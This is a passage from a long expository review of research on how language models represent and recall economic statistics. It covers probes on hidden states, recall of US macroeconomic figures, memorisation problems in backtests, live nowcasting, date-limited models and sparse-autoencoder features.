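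Yet the text answers are closer to the truth. They miss by 0.42 percentage points on average, while the probe misses by 0.50 because all its estimates are too high. Rank correlation ignores that kind of error, as does ordinary correlation, which the researchers also report and which led them to the same conclusions. Their results establish that the probe is better at telling which of two counties has more late mortgages, but are weaker evidence that it gives a better figure for either county.

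### Larger models, reasoning and labelled examples

Buckmann and colleagues found a gap between the probes and the text answers in all four models they compared on the American counties and companies. The models had between 1 and 70 billion parameters, and this time the probes used the last layer of each. The probes improved steadily with model size, and the text answers also improved, but less consistently. For the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, the probe's rank correlation was on average 0.16 higher than the text answers', and the gap was wider for the smaller models.

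The researchers also tested whether a model could close the gap by working the answer out. Putting five solved examples in the prompt and telling the model to think carefully first both did worse on average than the plain unfinished sentence. They then compared Qwen 2.5 32B with QwQ-32B, which was built from it and trained to reason at length before answering. Asked about late mortgages in Atlantic County, New Jersey, QwQ sensibly started with a guess at the national rate, then considered Hurricane Sandy and the county's economic troubles. Its answers used a median of 1,767 tokens, against 8 for Qwen 2.5. QwQ did much better on the three county statistics where Qwen 2.5 had done worst, but not consistently better overall. A probe on Qwen 2.5 beat the text answers of both models on most statistics.

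Buckmann and colleagues conclude that a few dozen official figures are enough to train the probe in many cases. They retrained it on samples of 25, 50 and 100 places or companies, and with 50 it already beat the text answers on nearly every statistic.

These models, including the early reasoning model QwQ, all date from 2024 or early 2025. Buckmann and colleagues left larger open models, such as Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek V3, for future work. As of October 2026, nobody seems to have repeated their county tests on newer open models, so it isn't known whether the gap has narrowed.

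### Where the probes fail

Comparing a probe's estimates with the model's written answers is uneven, because the probe learns from official figures and the model answers without them. A more accurate probe therefore may not show that the model has knowledge missing from its answers. Suppose Llama's hidden state for a county reflects only that the place is rural, poor and in the South. A probe trained on official data can learn that such counties have many late mortgages. Its estimates would then be good, but the link between poverty and late payment would have come from the data, and the model might contain no estimate of late mortgages.

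When a prompt names a statistic, the model might compute an estimate and store it in the same format whatever the quantity. A probe trained on income, rent and population could then also estimate late mortgage payments, without training on any official figures for them. Buckmann and colleagues tested this by training a small neural network on all but one of the statistics in a dataset and applying it to the one they had left out. It usually did worse than the model's text answers, and a linear model did no better. They also trained on the same statistic from elsewhere, for example using unemployment in Britain and Europe to predict unemployment in American counties. That was also worse than the text answers on average, sometimes by a wide margin.

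These failures are evidence against a common format for economic quantities, or at least one that this method can find. A probe for unemployment seems to work only for one set of places. But a failed probe may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong variable, as the Othello work showed. The model might, for example, encode a county's rate relative to its country's average, though nobody has yet found such a scheme for these statistics.

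Another experiment used probes trained on large areas to estimate the same statistics for smaller ones, because official bodies often publish figures only for large areas. The researchers trained probes on American states and used them to estimate figures for counties, then did the same with larger and smaller regions in the European Union and Germany. The estimates were more accurate than the text answers on most statistics. In the American data, they were also generally more accurate than giving every county its state's figure, though in Germany that simple method did well on many statistics.

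The main exception was population, for which estimates from Llama models were worse than random, even though population is the statistic those models output most accurately. Microsoft's Phi-3 model did not have this problem. A likely cause is that the probe had to fit 4,096 weights to only 51 examples (the states plus the District of Columbia). Many properties of a hidden state could distinguish Texas from Vermont, but only some of them also distinguish a large county from a small one. A probe can therefore fail on a quantity that the model outputs accurately, so the success or failure of any single probe should be interpreted cautiously.

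### Training on the model's own answers

Buckmann and colleagues repaired the failed transfer without using official figures for the target statistic. They trained the network on official figures for the other statistics and, for the target, on the model's own text answers as if they were correct. The network's estimates were almost always more accurate than those text answers, by 7.2 points of rank correlation on average.

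It may seem odd that a network can improve on its teacher. The reason is that it cannot easily copy errors that follow no pattern. Write the text answer for county *i* as the true value plus an error:

$$\tilde{y}_i = y_i + e_i$$

A network trained on many counties learns roughly the average label for each kind of hidden state *h*:

$$f(h) \approx E[\tilde{y} \mid h] = E[y \mid h] + E[e \mid h]$$

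If the errors have nothing to do with the hidden state, the last term is the same for every county and does not affect their order. Suppose the model answers either 1 or 2 per cent for every county, and answers 2 slightly more often for poor ones. Each answer is crude, but the average over many similar counties rises gradually with poverty, and the network learns that gradual rise. The researchers also stopped training early, and they cite work showing that networks tend to learn correct labels before they memorise wrong ones.

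This is their best evidence that the model encodes more about a statistic than it states, because the network was never trained on an official figure for that statistic. It isn't quite conclusive, since income, rent and late mortgage payments tend to be correlated, and the official figures for the other statistics could have taught the network to recognize a prosperous county. But those figures alone were not enough in the earlier experiment, so the text answers must have contributed something. The method also depends on the errors in those answers having no pattern. If a model consistently overestimates burglary in rich regions, the network will learn to do so as well.

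The hidden states also helped fill gaps in a table of statistics, a task called imputation. The researchers deleted random entries and estimated them with three standard methods, first using only the other statistics for the same place, then adding 25 numbers that summarise the hidden state for its name. For American counties, adding the hidden states cut the average error by 14 per cent. Llama's hidden state for a county's name therefore contains some information that the county's other statistics lack. That information may be quite simple, however. The standard methods were not given the counties' locations, and because the deletions were random, figures for other counties in the same state were usually still available. Adding a column of state names might therefore have produced part of the same gain.

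### How much of this is word association?

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes could have predicted latitude well by combining country averages. Holding out whole states rules out the same shortcut with state averages, because a probe trained without any Mississippi counties can't have learned Mississippi's average. It may still have learned what the Deep South is like from Alabama and Louisiana. The European probes were tested on countries left out of training and still reached 0.94 for household income, but incomes differ so much between western and eastern Europe that a probe would score high just by roughly telling which half a region is in.

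Results within states are more informative because the counties all share a state label. Buckmann and colleagues found that the probe beat the text answers in most states with at least 50 counties on seven of the eight statistics they could test, all except population. The model's hidden states therefore seem to contain information about individual counties. But text answers that take only a few values are easy to beat within a state, and the comparison doesn't show what kind of information the probe is using.

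Fitting the same probe to static word vectors as a control, as Barenholtz did for places and dates, would help to settle this, but Buckmann and colleagues did not do it. The earliest layer they tried was the fifth, where the probe did worse than at later layers. That suggests the model's processing adds something, but by the fifth layer the model has already combined the words of the name.

Word vectors would probably do fairly well. In *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015) used vectors that Word2Vec had learned from 100 billion words of news to predict facts about countries and cities. They fitted a simple formula on some of the countries and tested it on others. Their error score for each attribute was the median number of places by which a country's prediction was off in the ranking, divided by the number of countries. A score of 0.1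 means that the typical prediction is off by a tenth of the list.

| Attribute of countries | Word vectors | Always predicting the average |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per person | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Military spending as a share of GDP | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| Total GDP | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Population | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Government debt as a share of GDP | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Casualties | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Gupta and colleagues attribute the pattern to what people write about. Journalists often describe countries as rich or developed, and "Luxembourg" appears near words such as "broadband" more often than "India" does. Word vectors can therefore rank countries by wealth per person without containing any GDP figures. Totals are harder to predict because fewer words are associated with a large total. The vectors also predict telephone codes well, because neighbouring countries have similar ones, but not the numeric codes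 that standards bodies assign roughly alphabetically. For government debt and casualties, the vectors did worse than predicting the average.

Llama's text answers for American counties show the opposite pattern, with a rank correlation of 0.90 for population and 0.46 for GDP per person. This is limited evidence because countries and counties differ, but it suggests that Llama's population figures come from numbers it read, since averaged associations between words would not supply them. Such associations could much more easily explain the probes' success with income, late mortgages and similar statistics.

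Newer models clearly make associations of this kind. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) reports how models rate China's 31 mainland provinces and equivalent regions on traits such as competence and friendliness. The competence ratings from GPT-5.4, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Flash had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.87 with income per person. These results come only from the models' answers and concern stereotypes, but a probe for regional income could still do well by picking up a region's reputation.

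Fame is another possible shortcut. *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022) shows that how often a country's name appears in training text affects how an older model, BERT, represents it. Common names are split into fewer pieces, and their representations are more distinct from those of other countries. Large counties and companies presumably also appear in more texts, which could partly explain the very high scores for population, total assets and market value, all measures of size.

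*Structured but Silent* (2026), a study on an unrelated subject, shows how much a missing baseline can matter. It examines whether models' hidden states reveal what capabilities a user's query calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe was right 94 per cent of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 68 per cent of the time, even with four examples in the prompt. But a classifier that merely counted the words in the query, without using a language model, reached 83 per cent, so the wording alone could account for more than half the gap. On queries with deliberately misleading wording, the probe still clearly outperformed the word-count classifier, by 60 per cent to 39, so the hidden states did contain something extra. The county results need the same comparison to establish how much of the 16-point gap reflects knowledge inside the model.

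They also don't include an intervention, so we don't know whether the model uses what the probes find. I think that Llama's hidden states contain a rich description of a county, that the probe learns from the official figures how to turn this description into a particular statistic, and that the model itself has at most a rough estimate of that statistic.

### Getting the information out in words

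Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023), in *GeoLLM*, tried instead to get regional statistics from models' answers. They gave models a place's coordinates, its address and the names of ten nearby places, and trained them further to rate the place from 0.0 to 9.9 on population, income or another measure. After GPT-3.5 was trained on 1,000 American postal areas, its ratings explained 87 per cent of the variation in home values and 55 per cent of that in mean income. Averaging the five nearest places in the training data explained 59 and 22 per cent.

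Place names mattered far more than coordinates. With the full prompt, GPT-3.5 explained 73 per cent of the variation in population density around the world, and only one point less without the coordinates. With coordinates alone, it explained 22 per cent and Llama 2 explained none. The models' knowledge of places seems to depend on what they have read about the names, which fits the associative account better than the idea that they look up points on a map.

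Manvi and colleagues did include a baseline with word vectors, and GPT-3.5 easily outperformed it. For home values, the vectors and map data together explained 46 per cent of the variation. But the vectors were trained only on the addresses and place names in the task's own data, not on what newspapers or encyclopedias say about those places. This made them a much weaker baseline than the vectors that Gupta's group or Barenholtz used. Like the probes, these models also learned from official figures during their further training.

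*What can LLM tell us about cities?* (2024), a study of 41 statistics about cities and neighbourhoods, comes closest to a direct comparison of the methods. Li, Wang and colleagues asked models for each figure directly, and also fitted prediction formulas to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. Direct questions worked well when the figures were easy to find online. For average home values in 200 American cities, GPT-4o's direct answers had about an eighth of the error of the best alternative. But for the mining output of 245 Chinese cities, 94 per cent of the answers were "5" or "50". Repeating a question also helped to separate knowledge from guesswork, because answers on Covid-19 in Los Angeles hardly changed, while those on mining in Tianjin varied widely.

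The results for hidden states were weaker here than in the Bank of England study. In 11 of the 41 tasks, predictions from the hidden states had a larger error than always guessing the average. But many of the datasets were small, and the error measure gives heavy weight to a few big misses, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

Li and colleagues also tried a third method. They asked the model which features of a city would help to predict the statistic, then asked it to score each city on those features from 0 to 10. For carbon emissions, the features were population, GDP, average temperature and built-up area. A formula fitted to Llama's stated scores did about as well overall as one fitted to its hidden states. So a model can state at least some of what a probe extracts, if it is asked about things that people write about, such as whether a city is large or rich, and someone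 else supplies the formula that turns its answers into a statistic.

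## Memory of macroeconomic figures and grasp of economic relationships

Newspapers, textbooks and central bank reports print national statistics far more often than a single county's late-mortgage rate, so recall is even more likely to explain a good answer about the national economy. A model's answer that American output fell in late 2008 may come from having learned how a banking crisis affects spending, or from having memorized the figure. Almost all the evidence on this question comes from models' answers. The exceptions are a test on embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and some probes on models trained only on text up to a fixed date.

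### Recall of American statistics since the 1940s

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) measured how much American economic history Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, could reproduce without web access. Crane and Soto work at the Federal Reserve Board. For each quarter since the 1940s, they asked the model for the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation over the previous year, and the annualised growth of real GDP and of industrial production. They told it to reason step by step, asked each question ten times and averaged the answers.

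The table gives the root mean squared error, in percentage points, for four of the decades. This is the square root of the average squared miss, so it is close to a typical miss but gives large misses extra weight.

| Decade | Unemployment | Consumer prices | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
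| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

Claude's unemployment figures are close to the true ones almost all the way back to the Second World War, and its consumer price figures are fairly close. Its GDP growth figures follow the booms and recessions but miss many of the swings from one quarter to the next. Its industrial production figures miss nearly all of these swings.

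Claude's greater accuracy on unemployment than on GDP growth may reflect how the two series behave rather than how much of each it memorised. Unemployment usually changes little between quarters, so a model that had retained one figure a year could fill in the rest. GDP growth can jump from 1 per cent to 4 and back again, and a model couldn't infer the jump from the neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues similarly note that Claude's larger errors before the 1990s may reflect a shortage of old texts, but that the economy was also more volatile then.

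Claude's written reasoning suggests that it partly infers some of these answers, as an economist who had forgotten the figure might well do. Crane and colleagues reproduce an example in which they asked it for the first published growth figure for the last quarter of 1945. Claude mentioned the end of the war, the likely fall in government spending and the release of consumer demand, gave a range of -2 to -5 per cent, and settled on -3.5.

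### Later data in estimates of the past

Statistical agencies revise GDP several times after first publishing it. Crane and colleagues asked Claude for the first published figure and, separately, for the fully revised one, then checked which official series the answers resembled. For 1980 to 2019, the weighted averages that best fit the answers were

$$\text{answer when asked for the revised figure} \approx 0.59\,R + 0.41\,F$$

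$$\text{answer when asked for the first figure} \approx 0.34\,R + 0.66\,F$$

where *R* is the revised growth rate and *F* the first published one. If the agency first announced 2 per cent and later changed it to 4, Claude would tend to answer about 3.2 when asked for the revised figure and 2.7 when asked for the first. The likely reason is that texts about GDP rarely make clear which version they are quoting.

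They also tested whether growth in the next quarter affects Claude's estimate for the current one, even when the prompt forbids the use of later information. They needed a measure of what nobody could have known at the time, and took it from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running American survey:

$$\varepsilon_t = y_t - \hat{y}_t \qquad\qquad \omega_{t+1} = y_{t+1} - \text{SPF}_{t+1}$$

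Here *y* is actual growth, ŷ is Claude's estimate and SPF is the survey's forecast one quarter ahead. ε is Claude's error about this quarter, and ω is the amount by which next quarter's growth differs from the survey's forecast. If Claude followed its instructions, ε and ω should be unrelated.

A simple comparison found no relation between future surprises and Claude's estimates for the current quarter. A relation appeared when the researchers controlled for current growth, growth in the two previous quarters and the survey's forecast. Each percentage point of future surprise then went with an estimate 0.16 points higher from 1990 on, excluding 2020, and 0.27 points higher from 1960 to 1989. The relation disappeared over the whole period with 2020 included. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, which seems right, but if Claude blends neighbouring quarters, that would also explain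 why its GDP series is so much smoother than the real one.

Claude's knowledge of release dates is similarly imprecise. It could usually date a past release to within a few days. Across all the major statistics, though, there was a good chance that on any given day it would treat at least one figure as known before it was published.

### Why forecasts of the past prove little

Economists often test a language model by telling it to pretend it is March 2010, for example, and to forecast the next quarter. When Crane and colleagues did this with Claude, its errors were similar in size to those of professional forecasters, and often smaller. Claude's errors were only modestly larger than when it was allowed to use everything it knew, including the answer.

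*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) argues that such results can't be trusted at all. The researchers asked GPT-4o, whose training text ends in October 2023, whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5 per cent, as it does in about half of all quarters. They told it to ignore everything after 2010, but this made no difference: it was right 97.6 per cent of the time for quarters before that date and 98.0 per cent for quarters after it. For quarters after its real cutoff, it was right 40 per cent of the time. That figure must rest on a handful of quarters, since the paper dates from November 2025, but 98 per cent is still too accurate for any plausible forecaster.

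GPT-4o also gave some past levels of the S&P 500 share index exactly. Crane and colleagues found much worse recall in Claude, whose GDP errors would put many quarters on the wrong side of the threshold. They suspect the difference comes from the model or the wording of the prompts.

The general argument of Lopez-Lira and colleagues doesn't depend on these numbers. Let *Q* be a question set in 2007, and let θ stand for a model's trained weights. The researcher wants one thing and gets another:

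$$\text{wanted: } f_{\theta_{2007}}(Q) \qquad\qquad \text{observed: } f_{\theta}(Q)$$

If a model trained on text from after 2007 is asked to make a forecast as if it were 2007, a correct answer could reflect skill or memory, whereas a model trained only on text up to 2007 could not have memorized the outcome. A wrong answer from the later model is no more informative, because the model may be imitating someone who doesn't know what happened. Prompting cannot solve this problem, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The problem also affects tasks that involve no forecast. A model that has read about the crash of 2008 may judge whether a 2007 article about housing is optimistic differently from one that has not.

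Researchers often remove names and dates from a text to stop a model from relying on memory, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that this often fails. They gave GPT-4o a transcript of managers at the furniture maker Ethan Allen discussing the company's results, with every name, number, place and date masked. The model still identified the company, the quarter and the year. For Apple's transcripts, it got the quarter and year right 93.2 per cent of the time.

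They also computed embeddings for unfinished sentences, such as a statement of the GDP growth rate for late 2020 with the number left out, and found that these embeddings help to predict inflation and unemployment. This is weaker evidence of memorisation than the recalled figures, because inflation and unemployment change slowly and an embedding that encoded only the date might also help to predict them.

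The models may still have skill, but researchers cannot judge it from their answers about the past. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about invented conditions that have no recorded outcome, by waiting for events after the model's knowledge cutoff, or by training a model only on text up to some year and testing it on what followed.

### Five invented economic conditions

Czasonis, Song and Turkington (2024), in *The Economic Logic of Large Language Models*, took the first approach. They work for State Street, an asset manager, so the research comes from an industry that would use such models. They described an economy by five conditions: interest rates, inflation, government spending, share returns and the yield spread, which is the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates on government debt. Each could be low, medium or high, giving 243 combinations. For each combination,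 they asked a model whether growth in the same period would be positive or negative, without naming a country or date. Their main model was Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, and they averaged ten answers to each question.

The 243 answers can be broken down to show how Mistral relates each condition, and each pair of conditions, to growth. To isolate the effect of inflation, for example, Czasonis and colleagues set it to low, medium and high in turn and averaged the answers over the other conditions. Mistral associated growth with high share returns and low inflation, as most economists would. It also combined conditions, associating high inflation with weak growth most strongly when share returns were middling. The researchers then fitted two standard statistical models to American data. Mistral's straight-line effects for each condition had correlations of 0.69 and 0.66 with those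 of the two models, but its effects for pairs of conditions had a correlation of about zero. Mistral therefore seems to have learned the usual direction of each effect from text, but the way it combines conditions came from somewhere other than these data and may or may not be sound.

Czasonis and colleagues tested the accuracy of the answers using real conditions from 176 American quarters between 1980 and 2024. Mistral was right 72 per cent of the time, compared with 68 and 67 per cent for the statistical models, a result they present as a success for the language model. Always answering "positive" would have been right 88 per cent of the time, because the economy grew in 155 of the 176 quarters. The larger models in the study, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, also scored below 88 per cent. The statistical models did no better partly because the researchers made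 them predict contractions as often as Mistral did.

The published quarter-by-quarter results are more informative than the hit rate. Mistral inferred a contraction in 52 quarters, and the economy shrank in 12 of them, or 23 per cent. It inferred growth in 120, and the economy shrank in 8 of those, or 7 per cent. In the other four quarters, its ten answers were evenly split. So it does identify conditions that tend to accompany recessions, but it infers contractions far too often. It also inferred growth for both quarters of the 2020 collapse, understandably, since none of the five conditions describes a pandemic.

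Memory is less of a worry here than with dated questions, but it still matters, because a combination such as high inflation and high interest rates would remind any reader of American history of the early 1980s. A more serious limit is that the questions are about conditions that occur together, so a model can answer them without understanding causes. Someone who knew only that share prices usually fall in recessions would do quite well on this test, but might also conclude that a government could end a recession by buying shares.

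### Forecasts made before the figures exist

*Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on figures that had not yet been published, so they could not have memorised them. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 estimated sixteen American statistics covering November 2025 to March 2026. Every hour until each official release, the models produced a nowcast, an estimate of a figure for a period under way or just over. However, all four could search the web, so the test measures what a model can do with current information as well as what it learned in training.

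The yardstick was the Bloomberg consensus, the median forecast of a panel of professional economists. Zhao and colleagues wanted mistakes about important statistics to count for more, and they let the stock market decide which are important. For statistic *i*, let *X* be the published value, *X*ᶜ the consensus and σ the usual size of the consensus's error. The standardised surprise, and its effect on share prices around the release, are

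$$S_i = \frac{X_i - X_i^c}{\sigma_i} \qquad\qquad r_i = \beta_i S_i + u_i$$

where *r* is the return on S&P 500 futures from five minutes before the release to thirty minutes after it, and *u* is everything else that moved the market. They estimated β from releases between 2010 and October 2025. For consumer prices it is about -0.11 per cent, so inflation one typical surprise above the consensus has tended to lower share prices by that much. Putting a model's nowcast in place of *X* gives the return that the nowcast implies, r̂. The score compares its errors with those of the consensus, which by definition implies no surprise and so a return of zero:

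$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum r_i^2 - \sum (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}{\sum r_i^2 + \sum (r_i - \hat{r}_i)^2}$$

A model that matches the consensus scores 0, and one that beats it scores above 0. The maximum is 1, but even a model that got every statistic exactly right would score lower because of the market movements in *u*.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, a tie with the consensus. The other three scored somewhat lower, and the smaller Qwen3 did no better than a standard statistical method that extrapolates each series from its own past. The right-hand column of the table uses ordinary forecast errors and covers only the figures for February and March 2026.

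| Part of the economy | Market-based score | Forecast errors compared with the consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Models above the consensus, GPT-5 highest | No real improvement on GDP or durable goods orders; Claude and Qwen3 level or slightly better on industrial production and the manufacturing survey just before release |
| Demand and inflation | Models below, except GPT-5 near zero | All worse or no better on consumer prices, the price index that the Federal Reserve targets, consumer spending and retail sales; all better on producer prices and the services survey near release |
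| Jobs | All near zero | All better on payrolls; only GPT-5 and Claude better on unemployment |
| Housing | Models above, Qwen3-235B highest | Usually better just before release, with Claude the most consistent |

Consumer prices, retail sales and the Federal Reserve's preferred price index account for 87 per cent of the average model's shortfall. Zhao and colleagues suggest that economists are hard to beat on inflation because they have studied it so closely, and that models do better on housing because they pick up fresh weekly data. Five months of releases are too few to confirm either explanation. The two measures sometimes rank models differently. For example, Qwen3-235B has the best score on housing but was among the weakest there by ordinary error.

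The models seem unlikely to have copied professional forecasts they found online. Their last nowcasts before a release typically differed from the consensus by 0.42 of a usual surprise, and the gap did not shrink as the release approached. Most of the web pages GPT-5 cited in explaining later nowcasts were official statistics. Some explanations included arithmetic, and over 93 per cent of the calculations that the researchers checked were correct. GPT-5's forecast differed from the result of its own calculation in about 70 per cent of the cases where the researchers could compare the two, and it often gave a reason, such as weak recent production. These explanations may not describe how the model arrived at its forecasts.

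One episode looks more like economic reasoning. On 8 April 2026, GPT-5's estimate of annual inflation for March jumped from about 2.7 to 3 per cent within hours. That day, a government report showed an unexpectedly large fall in petrol stocks, and the Federal Reserve published minutes that included warnings of higher inflation. The jump was roughly what petrol's share of household spending would imply. The official figure turned out to be 3.3 per cent. GPT-5 may have revised its estimate because it had learned how fuel costs feed into consumer prices, or it may have just read a commentator making the same point.

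Forecasts can also be accurate because they are cautious. In July and August 2026, Zhao and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone with a team of agents built on the same model, in which one agent researched and another checked. The team scored +0.020, beating the economists' consensus, while the single model scored -0.080. On average, the single model's forecasts differed from the consensus by more than the actual figures did, and they were in the right direction only 38 per cent of the time. The team got the direction right 54 per cent of the time, little better than chance, but stayed much closer to the consensus.

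Even a much better forecasting record would not show whether language models understand what causes economic changes. The statistical method in this comparison has no information about why prices or output change, yet it matched one of the language models. A forecast can be accurate by relying on any pattern that lasts until the next official release, and no release shows what would have happened under a different policy.

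### Models trained only up to a given year

A live test also yields few results, and it may be years before it includes a recession. Training a model on text that stops at a given date avoids both problems. Researchers could ask a model that had read nothing later than 2007 to forecast the financial crisis and every quarter since, and its answers could not come from memory. Songrun He and colleagues built a series of such models, called ChronoGPT. Crane and colleagues note that date-limited models are much smaller than commercial ones, so if one forecast badly, its size could be the reason.

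The approach works only if no later text gets into the training data. In *Agent Verifiers in Counterfactual Analysis*, Murugaboopathy, Alam and colleagues (2026) looked for knowledge of later events in ChronoGPT models with cutoffs in 2007, 2014 and 2024. They gave the models old biographies of people who were then alive and fitted linear probes to the hidden states to predict when each person would die. If knowledge of later deaths affects how a model represents an old biography, the probes should do better on the models with later cutoffs.

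Later versions showed no consistent improvement. Rank correlations with the true year of death were zero or negative for every version. A cruder measure scored how well each version identified who would die relatively late, with 0.5 being chance. For a group of 76 people, the score rose from 0.56 for the earliest version to 0.70 for the latest, but for a group of 184 it fell from 0.53 for the 2014 version to 0.42 for the 2024 one. A second test used old Wikipedia pages about cities that earthquakes later struck. In models trained after the earthquake, those cities moved no closer to disaster vocabulary than comparable cities did.

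These results are weak evidence on whether the 2007 model is clean. The probe also found nothing in the 2024 model, whose training data could have included those deaths, so it might well miss a leak in the earlier one. Murugaboopathy and colleagues showed one way this can happen. The probe recovered the year of death almost perfectly when it was written at the start of a biography but found nothing when it was at the end, because it used only the hidden states of the first 16 tokens, which ChronoGPT computes before it reaches the rest of the text.

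They also showed that even a very small leak can matter, using a different model, the 70-million-parameter Pythia. They trained a small add-on to it on two sets of texts that differed in a single record, which gave an invented person's year of death as 2031 in one set and 2041 in the other. Even after they added random noise to the add-on's weights, a probe identified which record the model had seen 93 per cent of the time, from a biography that mentioned neither year. With an unrelated person's biography, its accuracy was 91 per cent. Adding enough noise to hide the record ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. None of these tests involved an economic statistic, but inflation and GDP figures appear in far more documents than one invented death, so a date-limited model meant for economic forecasting would need very carefully dated training text.

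## Concepts active inside a model when it forecasts from economic news

A correct forecast does not show how the model produced it, and a linear probe can find only the quantity a researcher thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a small second network, gives a wider view by rewriting a hidden state as a long list of features. Nearly all of them are zero for any given text, and people can describe many of them in a few words. In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM*, Chen, Didisheim and colleagues (2026) used one to find which economic concepts affect a model's forecasts when it reads the news. Their evidence includes interventions, which the work on county statistics lacked.

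### How a sparse autoencoder works

The model was Gemma-2-9B-IT, a fairly small open model that Google released in 2024. At the layer the researchers studied, each of its hidden states has 3,584 numbers. The model needs to represent many more concepts than that, so it spreads each concept over many numbers, and each number plays a part in many concepts. The autoencoder tries to separate them. Its first half, the encoder, turns the hidden state *h* into a list *z* of 131,072 feature activations. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original from that list:

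$$z = f(W_e h + b_e) \qquad\qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0$$

The first term measures how much the rebuilt hidden state differs from the real one. The second counts the active features, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The network therefore learns to represent every hidden state with a few features from a very large set. The language model's own weights do not change.

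Each feature has its own column in the decoder, a vector *d*₍j₎ that the feature contributes to the hidden state. To steer the model, researchers add some multiple of that vector and let the remaining layers run as usual:

$$h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha\, d_j$$

A positive α raises the feature and a negative one lowers it.

Features have no names after training, so researchers usually collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and have another language model describe what those passages have in common. Many of the resulting labels are about subjects such as recipes and sport. Chen and colleagues instead started with 46 economic topics, had a GPT model write short phrases that a financial journalist might use about each, and recorded how strongly the phrases activated every feature.

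The researchers assigned each feature to the topic to which it responded both strongly and selectively. Suppose a feature's average activation is 6 on phrases about monetary policy, 3 on phrases about the yield curve and 0 on everything else. Monetary policy then accounts for about 67 per cent of the feature's above-average activity, and the yield curve for 33 per cent. Multiplying each activation by its share gives scores of about 4 and 1, so the feature is assigned to monetary policy. The researchers dropped features that responded to more than roughly ten topics, along with the weakest features within each topic, and kept 7,278.

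Researchers checked the labels by asking the model for three economic concepts while steering it towards one topic at a time. Steering towards derivatives produced words such as "option" and "straddle", and steering towards corporate governance produced "board" and "succession". The labels therefore predict vocabulary well, but a feature could pass this test without having the right effect on a forecast.

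### Forecasts from the Wall Street Journal

Chen and colleagues gave Gemma Wall Street Journal articles from 2000 to 2021 and asked whether each would increase, decrease or have an uncertain effect on an economic quantity. They asked this about fourteen quantities, changing only the quantity's name, and averaged the answers over the articles in each period. They compared the averages with the Survey of Professional Forecasters for thirteen of the quantities and with a survey of individual investors for the fourteenth, the S&P 500.

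The table gives correlations for nine of the thirteen. The "level" column covers the value forecasters expected, and the "revision" column covers how much they had changed their forecast since the previous survey.

| Quantity | Level | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Business investment (real, non-residential) | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Real GDP growth | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Real consumption growth | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Employment | 0.28 | 0.26 |
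| Consumer prices | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| GDP price deflator | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Industrial production | -0.16 | 0.36 |
| Interest rate on AAA corporate bonds | 0.09 | -0.02 |
| Interest rate on three-month Treasury bills | -0.40 | -0.20 |

The model's answers agree moderately with professional forecasts of growth and investment. They agree much less on the GDP price deflator, a broad measure of prices, where the correlation with forecast levels is too small to distinguish from zero. There is almost no relation for AAA bonds, and for Treasury bills the model's answers tend to move in the opposite direction from the forecasts. For industrial production, agreement is much stronger with forecast revisions than with levels. This makes sense because the question is which way a piece of news will push a quantity, which is closer to a change in a forecast than to the forecast itself.

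Chen and colleagues consider the results broadly in line with those of an earlier study of GPT-3.5, except for Treasury bills. They wanted only to establish that the model's answers were sensible enough to be worth analysing. They do not present the results as evidence of forecasting skill, since the model may have memorised what happened in those years.

### Which concepts influence the answers

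A feature can be very active without affecting the answer, so the researchers also measured how sensitive the answer was to each feature. They summarised the model's answer as the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and scored each feature *j* by multiplying its activation by the sensitivity at each token *s* of the article:

$$\ell = \log \frac{p(\text{increase})}{p(\text{decrease})} \qquad\qquad c_j = \sum_s z_{js}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_{js}}$$

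If a feature has an activation of 5 at one word, and each extra unit of activation raises ℓ by 0.02, the feature contributes 0.1 to ℓ. Removing it would lower the odds of "increase" over "decrease" by about 10 per cent. This figure is approximate because the effect may not be linear.

They then averaged the scores by month, grouped them into topics and five broad themes, and ranked the themes by the size of their contributions. The fourth column below, calculated from their list of topics, gives the share each theme would have if all 46 topics contributed equally.

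| Forecast | Leading theme | Share | Equal share | Largest topics within the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA bond rate | Financial markets | 31% | 20% | Fixed income 60% |
| Real consumption | Macroeconomics | 34% | 20% | GDP 48%, quantitative easing 24% |
| Business investment | Corporate finance | 61% | 28% | Investments 48%, capital spending 21% |

The active concepts differ by the variable being forecast, broadly as an economist would expect. The difference is largest for business investment. For consumption it is weaker than it looks, because corporate finance, which has the most topics, still accounts for 30 per cent.

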